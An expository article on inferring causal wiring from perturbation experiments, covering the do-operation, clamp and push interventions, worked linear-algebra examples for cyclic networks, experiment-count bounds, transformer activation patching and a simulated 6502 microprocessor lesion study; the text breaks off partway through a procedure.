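# Inferring causal wiring from perturbation experiments, in natural systems and in neural networks

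## What it means to recover wiring from interventions

Inferring causal wiring from perturbation experiments means working out which parts of a system act on which others by disturbing some parts and recording how the rest respond. Geneticists switch genes off, neuroscientists stimulate or destroy nerve cells, and since the late 2010s researchers have edited the internal signals of artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. The formal theory, now called causal discovery, grew out of statistics, beginning with the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Its basic distinction is between observation, which means recording variables as they vary by themselves, and intervention (or perturbation), which means changing a variable from outside.

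Suppose two neurons, A and B, tend to fire together. A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron that nobody recorded may drive both. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, point out that one unrecorded neuron could produce any joint pattern of activity in the other two, so better statistics on the same recordings will not show which explanation is right. The sign of a correlation can also mislead. In their example, A excites B, but the brain switches between a state where A is busy and B is quiet and a state where the reverse is true. An analyst who pools recordings from both states concludes that A suppresses B. Firing A with an electrode provides a different kind of evidence. If B reliably responds, then A acts on B, possibly through other cells.

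### Three variables that observation cannot sort out

Observational data can leave several causal graphs possible even when there are no hidden variables. If X, Y and Z are all correlated with one another, but the correlation between X and Z disappears among cases that share the same value of Y, three graphs fit equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists them: X acts on Y and Y on Z, Z acts on Y and Y on X, or Y acts on both X and Z. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) notes that no statistical test can pick out one graph from such a class, even with infinite observational data.

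Interventions can. The table shows which variables respond when an experimenter changes one of them from outside.

| True graph | Change X | Change Y | Change Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y and Z respond | only Z responds | nothing responds |
| X ← Y ← Z | nothing responds | only X responds | X and Y respond |
| X ← Y → Z | nothing responds | X and Z respond | nothing responds |

Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, consider an intervention on X, at one end. Changing X distinguishes the chain that starts at X from the other two graphs, but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Changing Y distinguishes all three in one experiment, so the choice of target matters.

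The graph X → Y ← Z does produce a distinctive pattern in passive data, because X and Z are unrelated overall but become related once Y is known. For example, rain and a sprinkler are unrelated, but if the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. Extra assumptions can also make a graph identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together determine it uniquely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough to assume that the variables depend on each other linearly and that their random noise does not follow a bell curve. If the noise does follow a bell curve, passive data still cannot distinguish the three graphs in the table.

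### What an intervention does to a model

The formal object behind these arguments is the structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables, each with one equation that computes it from its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and a noise term for whatever the model leaves out: Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, εᵢ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a gas grill, leaving out the noise:

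- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

The knob runs from 0 to 3 and the other inputs are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose somebody sets the flame to 1 by other means, such as the kerosene and match in the encyclopedia's example. To model this, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1", leave the other equations alone and solve again. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the change affects only variables that the arrows lead to from the flame. Replacing an equation in this way is the do-operation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(flame = 1).

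Setting a variable to a value can have very different implications from observing it at that value. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. When she has it, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; otherwise both probabilities are 0.1. The chance of a migraine is then about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she does not, although bananas do not cause her migraines. If she makes herself eat a banana or abstain regardless of her usual habits, the chance is 26% in either case.

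The do-operation clamps a variable, which means it fixes the variable's value and cuts it off from its causes. A push adds to the variable's value but leaves its causes in place. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines call these "structural" and "parametric" interventions (other authors say "hard" and "soft") and use income as their example. An experimenter who assigns people random incomes has still clamped income, because education and family background no longer affect it. An experimenter who gives everybody an extra $10,000 a year has pushed income, because education and family background still affect it.

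If a lottery determines people's incomes, a link between income and health cannot be due to family background, which is the main attraction of randomised trials. But clamping a variable, which means setting its value regardless of its usual causes, also removes the evidence about what those causes are. If A and B both act on C, an experimenter who clamps C finds it independent of both. Pushing C shifts its value while letting A and B still act on it, but this also preserves any correlation that comes from a hidden common cause.

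Clamps and pushes also differ in how many experiments they require when the experimenter can intervene on several variables at once. With one intervention per experiment, Eberhardt and Scheines report that N − 1 experiments are always enough for N variables, and sometimes necessary, for either kind. If the experimenter can intervene on many variables simultaneously and independently, clamps require about log₂(N) + 1 experiments and pushes require only one. For 16 variables, that is 15 experiments with single interventions, 5 with simultaneous clamps, and 1 with simultaneous pushes. These counts assume that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment. With real samples, pushes lose some of their advantage because the analysis requires more statistical tests, and more data to give those tests the same power.

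Laboratory interventions fit these types only roughly. A lesion, usually called an ablation in neural networks, removes or silences a part, which amounts to clamping it at zero or at whatever value represents its absence. Stimulation is more often a push. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) discuss neurons made sensitive to light. A light pulse might raise such a neuron's chance of firing from 0.2 to 0.3. An analyst who treats the pulse as a switch from silence to certain firing will underestimate the neuron's influence tenfold. The analyst can correct this, at least when the light reaches a single neuron, by dividing the change in the downstream neuron's firing by the change in the stimulated neuron's firing.

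### Direct and total effects

If perturbing A changes C, the influence may have travelled through B. The total effect of A on C is the influence along all paths, and the direct effect is the part that passes through no other variable in the model. A direct effect therefore becomes indirect when someone adds to the model the variable that carries it.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) discusses an old example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill has a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one. A trial that compares women on the pill with women off it measures the two effects combined. To measure the direct effect, one has to vary pill use while holding fixed everything between it and thrombosis, including pregnancy.

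Except in a linear system, the direct effect of one variable on another can depend on the values at which we hold the variables between them. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If we hold aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the drug has no effect, so what Pearl calls the "natural" direct effect is zero. The drug does work if we hold aspirin at one tablet, and this is a "controlled" direct effect. Both answers are correct, so a report of "the direct effect" is incomplete unless it gives the values at which the intermediate variables were held.

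Perturbation experiments mostly measure total effects. Lepperød and colleagues say that a neuron's measured response includes effects that pass through other cells, so inferring the direct effect requires a model. In the linear case, the calculation involves solving simultaneous equations.

### What the inference takes for granted

When C changes after someone disturbs A, concluding that a connection runs from A to C still relies heavily on five assumptions.

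- The intervention hits only its target. In a simulation by Lepperød and colleagues, light falls on neurons A and B alike and only B drives C, yet a standard correlation method finds a connection from A to C as well.
- The other mechanisms stay as they were. A cook who lights the grill with kerosene and splashes the meat has changed how the meat cooks as well as the flame, and cannot tell from the result what the flame did.
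- There are no hidden common causes. If nobody records that a laboratory has genetically modified both parents of a mouse for extra weight, the two parents' weights correlate as though one affected the other.
- There are no feedback loops. A heater warms a room and the warmth of the room switches the heater off, so neither comes first.
- Effects along different paths do not cancel. If the pill's direct harm exactly matched its protection through fewer pregnancies, a trial would find no effect at all.

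The causal-discovery literature calls the last of these "faithfulness". Neural-network researchers use that word for something else, so "no-cancellation assumption" is the safer name. The usual defence is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. When one variable acts on another along two paths in a linear model, the total effect is the sum of two products of coefficients, which is exactly zero only for a vanishingly small share of possible coefficients. But Squires and Uhler point out that in a small sample, a sum of 0.0015 looks the same as zero, and near-cancellations can take up a large share of the possible coefficients. The defence also depends on the system not having been tuned to cancel effects. A thermostat is designed so that an open window makes little difference to the room's temperature, and regulation of this kind is common in living things.

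Interventions solve some of these problems. Clamping A prevents any hidden common cause from influencing both A and its effects, though two unclamped variables may still share a hidden cause. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012) proves that, for linear systems, a sufficient set of experiments identifies the total effects and then the direct ones, even with feedback loops and hidden variables. The experiments must satisfy a condition for every ordered pair of variables; otherwise, two different models can fit all the results. "Fat-hand" interventions, which affect several variables at once, are harder to correct for, and Eberhardt and Scheines warn that their counts of experiments do not hold for them in general.

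### Three things called wiring

"Wiring" can mean the physical connections (such as synapses, copper tracks or gas pipes), the connections that carry signals, or the connections that a given behaviour uses. On the grill, a pipe joins the knob to the burner even when the gas is disconnected, but turning the knob then does nothing. While the meat is cooking, heat passes from the flame to the meat, but an explanation of why the flame responds to the knob can leave that link out.

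Neuroscientists have separate terms for some of these ideas, but confusion persists. "Functional connectivity" often means only correlated activity. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, a study of the fruit fly's brain, contrasts it with "effective connectivity", which researchers can establish by stimulating one node of a network while recording from another. Mehler and Kording argue that words like "connectivity" and "flow" encourage readers to interpret correlations causally, and they cite one of Kording's own earlier papers as an example. The review *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* warns that maps made by stimulation can differ substantially from the synaptic wiring diagram. One reason is that a neuron can respond strongly to another through intermediate cells, even if the two share no synapse.

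### Transformers, where the possible connections are known

Most language models are transformers, a type of artificial neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a form suited to tracing causes. The network receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The stream does no computing of its own. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

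The network alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from their streams, and adds a transformed version of the result to the token's own stream. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons) processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to that token's stream. The network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the numbers its components produce on a particular input.

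Since every layer adds to the same sum, any layer can in principle affect any later one. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights" for the pair. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers, which makes 18,336 possible layer-to-layer connections, even without splitting the attention layers into heads.

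*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats this computation graph as the full causal graph of the network. The network's structural equations are written in its code, whereas a biologist has to guess at those of a cell. The computation is deterministic, so the same input gives the same next-token probabilities, and chance enters only when software draws a token from them. An experimenter can read any activation, or overwrite it and let the rest of the code run as before, which is almost exactly the do-operation. The new value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's activation on a different input, as in activation patching.

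Within a single pass through the network, four of the five assumptions therefore hold by construction. Overwriting directly changes only its target, the weights stay fixed, every variable is observable, and the computation has no loops. The fifth assumption can still fail because effects can cancel. Running the same input twice also makes possible an experiment that Pearl considered rarely feasible with people, which tests the same individual with and without the treatment while holding the intermediate variables at their untreated values.

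The weights give the possible connections, but nobody can read off from them which ones produce a behavior such as refusing a harmful request, and Mueller and colleagues note that the full graph is too large to interpret directly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate what an intervention can establish. If overwriting a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, then that layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. This does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, because other accounts of the network may predict the same results, much as several graphs fitted the same correlations between X, Y and Z. Joshi and colleagues also hold that claims about what a particular prompt would have produced under an edit that nobody made are largely unverifiable. This seems too strong for raw activations, since anyone with the weights can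 make the edit and run the prompt again. It is more convincing for a concept such as honesty, where the experimenter must first decide which numbers in the network represent it.

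## A three-variable network solved by hand

In a linear system with three variables, one can calculate the direct effects from the measured total effects by hand. Suppose x₁ acts on x₂ with strength 0.5, x₂ acts on x₃ with strength 0.8, and x₃ acts back on x₁ with strength 0.5:

- x₁ = 0.5 × x₃ + e₁
- x₂ = 0.5 × x₁ + e₂
- x₃ = 0.8 × x₂ + e₃

The terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ stand for influences from outside the model. We set them to zero for now, so the undisturbed system rests at zero. The equations describe the values at which the system settles, so an experimenter has to hold each perturbation until the values stop changing.

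If we clamp x₁ at 1, x₂ settles at 0.5 and x₃ at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The clamp cuts x₁ off from its causes, so x₃ no longer affects it. Clamping the other two variables in turn completes the table.

| Settled value of | Clamp x₁ at 1 | Clamp x₂ at 1 | Clamp x₃ at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every variable responds to every other, so drawing an arrow for each response gives six connections, although only three exist. Ignoring the weaker responses doesn't reliably fix this. A cut-off of 0.45 happens to work here, but if the connection from x₁ to x₂ had a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the response to it would be weaker than the indirect effect of x₂ on x₁, which would still be 0.4.

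### From responses to connections

Write b₃₁ for the direct effect on x₃ of x₁, and b₃₂ for the direct effect on x₃ of x₂. When we clamp x₁ at 1, x₃ receives b₃₁ directly, plus b₃₂ times whatever x₂ has become. When we clamp x₂ at 1, it receives b₃₂ directly, plus b₃₁ times whatever x₁ has become. The table gives all the other numbers:

- 0.4 = b₃₁ + 0.5 × b₃₂
- 0.8 = b₃₂ + 0.4 × b₃₁

The only solution is b₃₁ = 0 and b₃₂ = 0.8, so x₁ affects x₃ only through x₂. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, build their method on equations of this form, one for each pair of clamped and free variables.

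A matrix inversion solves all the equations at once. Let R be the table of responses, with one column for each clamped variable, and let B be the table of direct effects, with a row for each variable that receives an effect and a column for each variable that exerts one. Consider the column of R for the clamp on x₁. Since x₂ and x₃ still obey their equations, each of them equals the sum of its inputs, and subtracting those inputs leaves zero. But x₁ sits at 1 while its input from x₃ is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which leaves 0.8. The other columns work the same way, with a remainder only at the clamped variable. In matrix notation,

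(I − B)R = Λ,

where I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere) and Λ has the remainders on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying both sides on the right by R⁻¹, the inverse of R, gives I − B = ΛR⁻¹.

The experimenter doesn't know Λ, because it depends on B. But no variable in the model acts directly on itself, so the diagonal of B is zero and the diagonal of I − B consists of 1s. Λ must therefore rescale each row of R⁻¹ so that its diagonal entry becomes 1. If D is the diagonal of R⁻¹, then Λ = D⁻¹ and

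B = I − D⁻¹R⁻¹.

For the ring, the two matrices are:

| Row | R⁻¹, column 1 | R⁻¹, column 2 | R⁻¹, column 3 | B, from x₁ | B, from x₂ | B, from x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.25 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | −0.625 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | −1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Dividing each row of R⁻¹ by 1.25 and subtracting the result from I gives B, which contains the three real connections and no others.

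The zero diagonal is a convention that we cannot test from settled values. If x₃ received only 0.4 times x₂ but also kept half of its own value from one moment to the next, it would still settle at 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 times x₂. Hyttinen and colleagues show that self-influence of this kind changes how fast a system settles but leaves every equilibrium the same once the incoming strengths are rescaled.

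Clamping two variables at once makes the algebra unnecessary. If we hold x₂ at 0 and set x₁ to 1, x₃ stays at 0, so there is no direct connection from x₁ to x₃. If we hold x₁ at 0 and set x₂ to 1, x₃ becomes 0.8, which is the weight of the direct connection from x₂ to x₃. The matrix inversion uses single clamps to calculate what the double clamps would have shown, which is valuable when a system has hundreds of variables and nobody can hold all but one of them fixed.

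### Pushes go round the loop

A push leaves the causes of x₁ in place, so its effect returns to x₁ through the loop. Suppose we apply a constant push of 1 to x₁. Each trip around the loop multiplies the effect by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so x₁ gains another 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008, and so on. The series 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … sums to 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. With x₁ at 1.25, x₂ settles at 0.625 and x₃ at 0.5, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 under the clamp.

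The settled responses to pushes of size 1 form the matrix T = (I − B)⁻¹, so B = I − T⁻¹ if the size of each push is known. If it isn't, dividing each column by the pushed variable's own response turns T into R, so 0.625 becomes 0.625 / 1.25 = 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. Lepperød and colleagues make the same correction for light pulses of uncertain strength. An analyst who skips it and enters the raw push responses into R, with 1s on the diagonal as though they came from clamps, gets a strength of 1.09 from x₂ to x₃ and a false inhibitory connection of −0.18 from x₁ to x₃.

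*Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) presented an early version of the method that already allowed pushes as well as clamps. Either way, the loop must not multiply its input by exactly 1, because I − B would then have no inverse and the equations no unique solution. Hyttinen and colleagues add that a brief shock, after which the variable is free to fluctuate, requires a different analysis.

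### The cost of a misreading

Suppose the experimenter misreads the response of x₃ to x₁ as 0.45 instead of 0.4 and gets everything else right. The first equation for x₃ becomes 0.45 = b₃₁ + 0.5 × b₃₂, and the solution becomes b₃₁ = 0.0625 and b₃₂ = 0.775. This small error creates a false connection from x₁ to x₃ and makes the true one from x₂ look weaker. The other four entries of B are still correct, because in this ring the misread number affects only the connections into x₃.

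The error of 0.05 grew to 0.0625 because the inversion multiplied it by 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), where 0.5 and 0.4 are the responses of x₁ and x₂ to each other. This factor increases as x₁ and x₂ become harder to move separately, because the data then contain less information about which of them acts on x₃. If both responses were 0.9, the factor would be about 5.3, and the same misreading would produce a false connection of about 0.26.

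With real measurements, hardly any entry of the calculated B is exactly zero, so the analyst must choose a cut-off or rank the possible connections by strength. Hyttinen and colleagues ranked them in simulations with 10 measured variables, using one passive observation and ten experiments that each clamped a single variable. In linear systems with loops and hidden causes, their method found the connections quite well once it had enough data. Another method, which assumed there were no loops or hidden causes, tended to get worse with more data because it added false connections to account for correlations it could not otherwise fit. They also report that clamping several variables at once gives more accurate estimates from the same total number of samples. Another remedy, common with gene data, is to favour solutions with few connections.

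### Hidden variables and cancelling paths

A hidden common cause doesn't change the inferred wiring here. Suppose an unrecorded variable h adds 1 to both x₂ and x₃. With x₁ clamped at 0, x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 1.8. With x₁ clamped at 1, they are 1.5 and 2.2. The differences are 0.5 and 0.4, the same as without h, so R and B don't change. This holds as long as h does not depend on the value the experimenter chooses for x₁, which random assignment ensures.

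Once we know B, we can also detect the hidden cause h from passive recordings. We subtract from each variable the part that B explains. If h varies, the remainders of x₂ and x₃ vary together, and their covariance measures h's influence.

Hiding a variable in the middle of a path changes the direct effects we calculate. If nobody records x₂, the calculation gives a direct effect of 0.4 from x₁ to x₃, which is correct for a model containing only those two variables but wrong as a description of a physical connection. The distortion is larger in an example from Hyttinen and colleagues, where x₁ affects x₂ directly with strength −0.7 and through a third variable with strength −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. If the third variable is hidden, the apparent direct effect is the sum, −1.34. In their example x₂ also affects x₁ with strength 0.9, so each pass around the loop in the reduced model multiplies a change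 by about −1.2. Run step by step, the reduced model would swing ever more widely, although the real system settles.

Exact cancellation is less of a problem than it first appears. Add a direct connection of −0.4 from x₁ to x₃ to the original ring. With x₁ clamped at 1, x₃ now receives 0.4 through x₂ and −0.4 directly, so it doesn't respond. An experimenter who equates "no response" with "no connection" will miss the new connection. The matrix inversion finds it. Clamping x₂ at 1 now gives x₃ = 0.667 and x₁ = 0.333, and the two equations for x₃ become

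- 0 = b₃₁ + 0.5 × b₃₂
- 0.667 = b₃₂ + 0.333 × b₃₁

with the solution b₃₁ = −0.4 and b₃₂ = 0.8. A complete set of responses from a linear system therefore makes the no-cancellation assumption unnecessary.

The no-cancellation assumption becomes tempting when an experiment is missing. If nobody can clamp x₂, only the first equation remains, and any pair of coefficients in the right proportion satisfies it. The true pair, −0.4 and 0.8, is one solution. Another is 0 and 0, which leaves x₃ with no incoming connections, and the no-cancellation assumption selects this wrong solution. Without a clamp on x₂, the wiring of the original ring is also ambiguous, even though nothing cancels there. Clamps on x₁ and x₃ would give exactly the responses in the first table if x₁ acted directly on x₃ with strength 0.4 and x₂ acted on nothing. Passive correlations between the unclamped variables don't resolve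 the ambiguity. Hyttinen and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of hidden common causes can always make the wrong model fit those correlations too.

### How many experiments it takes

The number of experiments needed depends on what the experimenter assumes. It is lowest when there are no loops, hidden common causes or cancellations, and the data are perfect. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, proved the N−1 bound for experiments that each randomise one variable. In the worst case, every variable is connected to every other, and passive data do not reveal the directions. If the experimenter never clamps either of two variables, the direction between them can remain unknown, so at most one variable can go without an experiment. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the number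 needed in this worst case.

Clamping many variables at once is far more economical. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, consider what a single experiment reveals about a pair of variables:

- If exactly one of the two is clamped, the experiment shows whether that one acts directly on the other.
- If neither is clamped, it shows whether a connection exists, but possibly not its direction.
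- If both are clamped, it shows nothing about the connection between them.

For each pair of variables, the experimenter needs either one experiment that clamps the first but not the second and another that clamps the second but not the first, or one that clamps exactly one of them and another that clamps neither. A binary code meets this requirement. The experimenter numbers N = 1,024 variables from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number with ten binary digits. The first experiment clamps every variable whose first digit is 1, the second clamps every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment clamps exactly one of the two. Variable 1,023 has a 1 in every digit and is clamped in all ten experiments, so the experimenter adds one passive observation. That makes log₂(N) + 1 = 11 experiments, compared with 1,023 with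 single clamps. With 1,000 variables, the number 1,023 can be left unused, and ten experiments are enough.

These designs may require clamping half of the variables at once. If no experiment can randomise more than 16 of the 1,024 variables, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula for limited experiments gives 191 experiments. *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery* shows that choosing the experiments at random reduces the expected number to the order of log log N, even for the least favourable graph.

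Loops invalidate this reasoning. In a system without loops, finding that x₁ acts on x₂ rules out any effect of x₂ on x₁, but in the ring each affects the other. For linear systems with loops and hidden causes, Hyttinen and colleagues prove that the direct effects are identifiable if and only if the experiments satisfy the pair condition. This condition requires that, for every ordered pair of variables, some experiment clamps the first and leaves the second free to respond. If it fails for the pair (x₂, x₃), as it did when nobody clamped x₂, the experiments can't determine the strength of the connection from x₂ to x₃, and usually can't determine the strengths of the other connections into x₃ either.

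Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, translate the pair condition into a counting problem that mathematicians had already solved. Each variable has a list of the experiments that clamp it. If the list for x₁ were contained in the list for x₂, no experiment would clamp x₁ while leaving x₂ free, so the pair condition requires that no list contain another. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the largest such collection consists of all lists that contain half of the experiments, rounded down if the number of experiments is odd. K experiments can therefore handle at most "K choose K/2" variables, the number of ways to pick half of K items.

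By this rule, four experiments cover six variables. In one design, the first experiment clamps x₁, x₂ and x₃, the second clamps x₁, x₄ and x₅, the third clamps x₂, x₄ and x₆, and the fourth clamps x₃, x₅ and x₆. Twelve experiments cover 924 variables and thirteen cover 1,716, so a system of 1,024 variables needs thirteen experiments.

| Variables | No loops or hidden causes, one clamp per experiment | No loops or hidden causes, many clamps | Linear with loops and hidden causes, one clamp per experiment | Linear with loops and hidden causes, many clamps |
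|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 100 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 11 | 1,024 | 13 |

The counts for systems with loops cover only the direct effects. Measuring the hidden common causes too requires every pair of variables to be free together at least once, which a single passive observation achieves. Two extra experiments for 1,024 variables seem well worth running, given how much stronger the other assumptions are, if the system is linear and the experimenter can clamp hundreds of variables at a time.

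### When the experiments fall short

Most real experiments cannot satisfy these conditions, so they yield a set of possible graphs. An interventional equivalence class contains all the graphs that imply the same pattern of dependence and independence in every experiment performed. In the previous section, passive data and a clamp on X could not distinguish X ← Y ← Z from X ← Y → Z, so these two graphs form such a class. Similarly, more than one explanation of a neural network can fit the same experimental results.

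*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) examines how large this remaining uncertainty typically is, rather than its worst case. It considers random networks without loops in which an experimenter clamps randomly chosen variables, one per experiment, and calculates the share of true connections whose direction is not recovered. In dense networks, the expected share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. In sparse networks, where each variable has a handful of connections regardless of network size, the guarantee on the average does not improve as the network grows, but individual networks deviate less from that average. The analysis allows hidden common causes but assumes that a clamp detectably shifts every variable downstream of it. A pair of cancelling paths would violate this assumption.

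In *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) study what can be inferred without any intervention. For linear systems whose noise does not follow a bell curve, they establish when two graphs with any arrangement of hidden variables and loops can produce exactly the same observations. Their algorithm recovers the whole class of equivalent graphs from data, and they believe it is the first to do so without restricting how the hidden variables connect. Choosing one graph from the class still requires extra information, such as an intervention.

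### What nonlinearity takes away

In a linear system, doubling a clamped value doubles every response, so one number describes each connection. Suppose instead that x₂ affects x₃ only when x₂ exceeds 0.6, and then with strength 0.8. Clamping x₁ at 1 brings x₂ to 0.5 and leaves x₃ at 0. Clamping x₁ at 2 brings x₂ to 1 and x₃ to 0.8, so no single matrix R describes both results.

The inversion still returns an answer. With all clamps at 1, the equations for x₃ are 0 = b₃₁ + 0.5 × b₃₂ and 0.8 = b₃₂ + 0.4 × b₃₁, which give b₃₂ = 1 and b₃₁ = −0.5. Because of the threshold, the formula produces a strong inhibitory connection from x₁ to x₃ that doesn't exist, and nothing in these three experiments reveals the error. A second set of clamps at a different value would reveal it, because the calculated strengths would change. Many nonlinear systems behave almost linearly under very small perturbations,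 but the result then describes only the state in which the experimenter perturbed them. With small perturbations around zero, this system would appear to have no connection from x₂ to x₃.

Clamping all variables but one still works in principle. If we hold x₂ at any fixed value and vary x₁, x₃ doesn't change, so the false connection disappears. This requires N experiments with N − 1 clamps each. We also have to test many combinations of values, since a connection may be active only in some of them, as with the drug that worked only with aspirin.

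Some nonlinear systems are regular enough that the shorter designs still work. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (2012) considers variables that are on or off, where each active cause has its own independent chance of switching an effect on. Essentially the same pair condition guarantees that these models are identifiable, even with hidden common causes, although the proof needs a very different method.

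No comparable condition is known for nonlinear systems in general. Sethuraman and Fekri (2025), in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders*, fit neural networks to data from clamping experiments and allow for nonlinearity, loops and hidden common causes together. They assume that the noise follows a bell curve, that a form of the no-cancellation assumption holds, and that the system settles at one equilibrium for any given noise. Even with unlimited data, they prove only that the fitted graph belongs to the same interventional equivalence class as the true one. In their simulations, passive data plus clamping each variable in turn was enough to recover the true graph perfectly, but they say it is an open problem which interventions guarantee this.

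## A simulated microprocessor with every transistor disabled in turn

Microprocessors are hard for linear methods because their parts are switches. A transistor has three terminals, and the voltage at one controls whether current can pass between the other two. Its effect on its neighbours is therefore close to all or nothing, and often depends on the state of other transistors. But engineers designed the whole device, so its wiring is known and results can be checked against it.

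Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor. This chip ran the Apple I and Commodore 64, and a virtually identical version ran Atari's early games console. The Visual6502 group had removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out from the images how the 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from this wiring list is accurate enough to run old video games, and it lets an experimenter read or change the state of any transistor.

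The chip's behaviours came from running three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and had no working joystick, so each behaviour was just the game starting up.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

To lesion a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced its input high, which left it permanently on. They then checked whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Of the 3,510 lesions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the remaining 385 stopped one or two games but not all three. (Their breakdown of this last group, 200 that stopped two games and 186 that stopped one, adds up to 386, so one of the published counts is off by one.)

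Jonas and Kording reject the idea that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic of lesion studies would imply. A processor works through a list of instructions stored in the game's program. For each instruction, it switches on the parts it needs, such as the circuit that adds two numbers, and every program uses the same parts. Suppose a lesion spoils the carry when two digits add up to more than one column can hold. A game that needs such a carry before its first frame will fail and a game that doesn't will start normally, though the transistor is part of an adder in both cases. It seems specific to Donkey Kong because of which two other games were tested, and a fourth game might need it too.

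The 1,565 harmless lesions are just as easy to misread. If a transistor is already on throughout start-up, forcing it on changes nothing, even if the game depends on it. Other transistors may matter only later in the game, or only when a second one has failed, which single lesions can't reveal.

Jonas and Kording think a better-chosen behaviour would have made the lesions more informative. If the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, a failure would have pointed to the parts that operation requires. One could also compare a program that only adds with one that only copies numbers, and look for the adder among the transistors that only the adding program needs. It may be possible to run such programs on the chip, but Jonas and Kording kept to the games because neuroscientists have no comparable control over an animal. Finding a task that engages only one aspect of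 a brain is extremely difficult.

### Which transistor acts on which

The lesions show how disabling each transistor affects a game, but not how it affects other transistors. The wiring list doesn't supply this information either, because it records which parts share a wire but not the direction of influence between them. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a survey of data for testing causal methods, also notes that the chip's physical connections are not enough to determine its causal graph.

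Jonas and Kording tried to use Granger causality to infer influence between regions of the chip from passive recordings. In this method, X counts as a cause of Y if the pasts of X and Y together predict Y better than the past of Y alone. The results correctly showed that the registers, small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But the analysis missed the influence in the opposite direction in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

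Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, perturbed individual transistors instead. Their unit of time is the half-clock, half a cycle of the signal that keeps the chip's parts in step. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a game undisturbed for a period of 128 half-clocks. Within each half-clock, record the state of every transistor at 30 successive updates.
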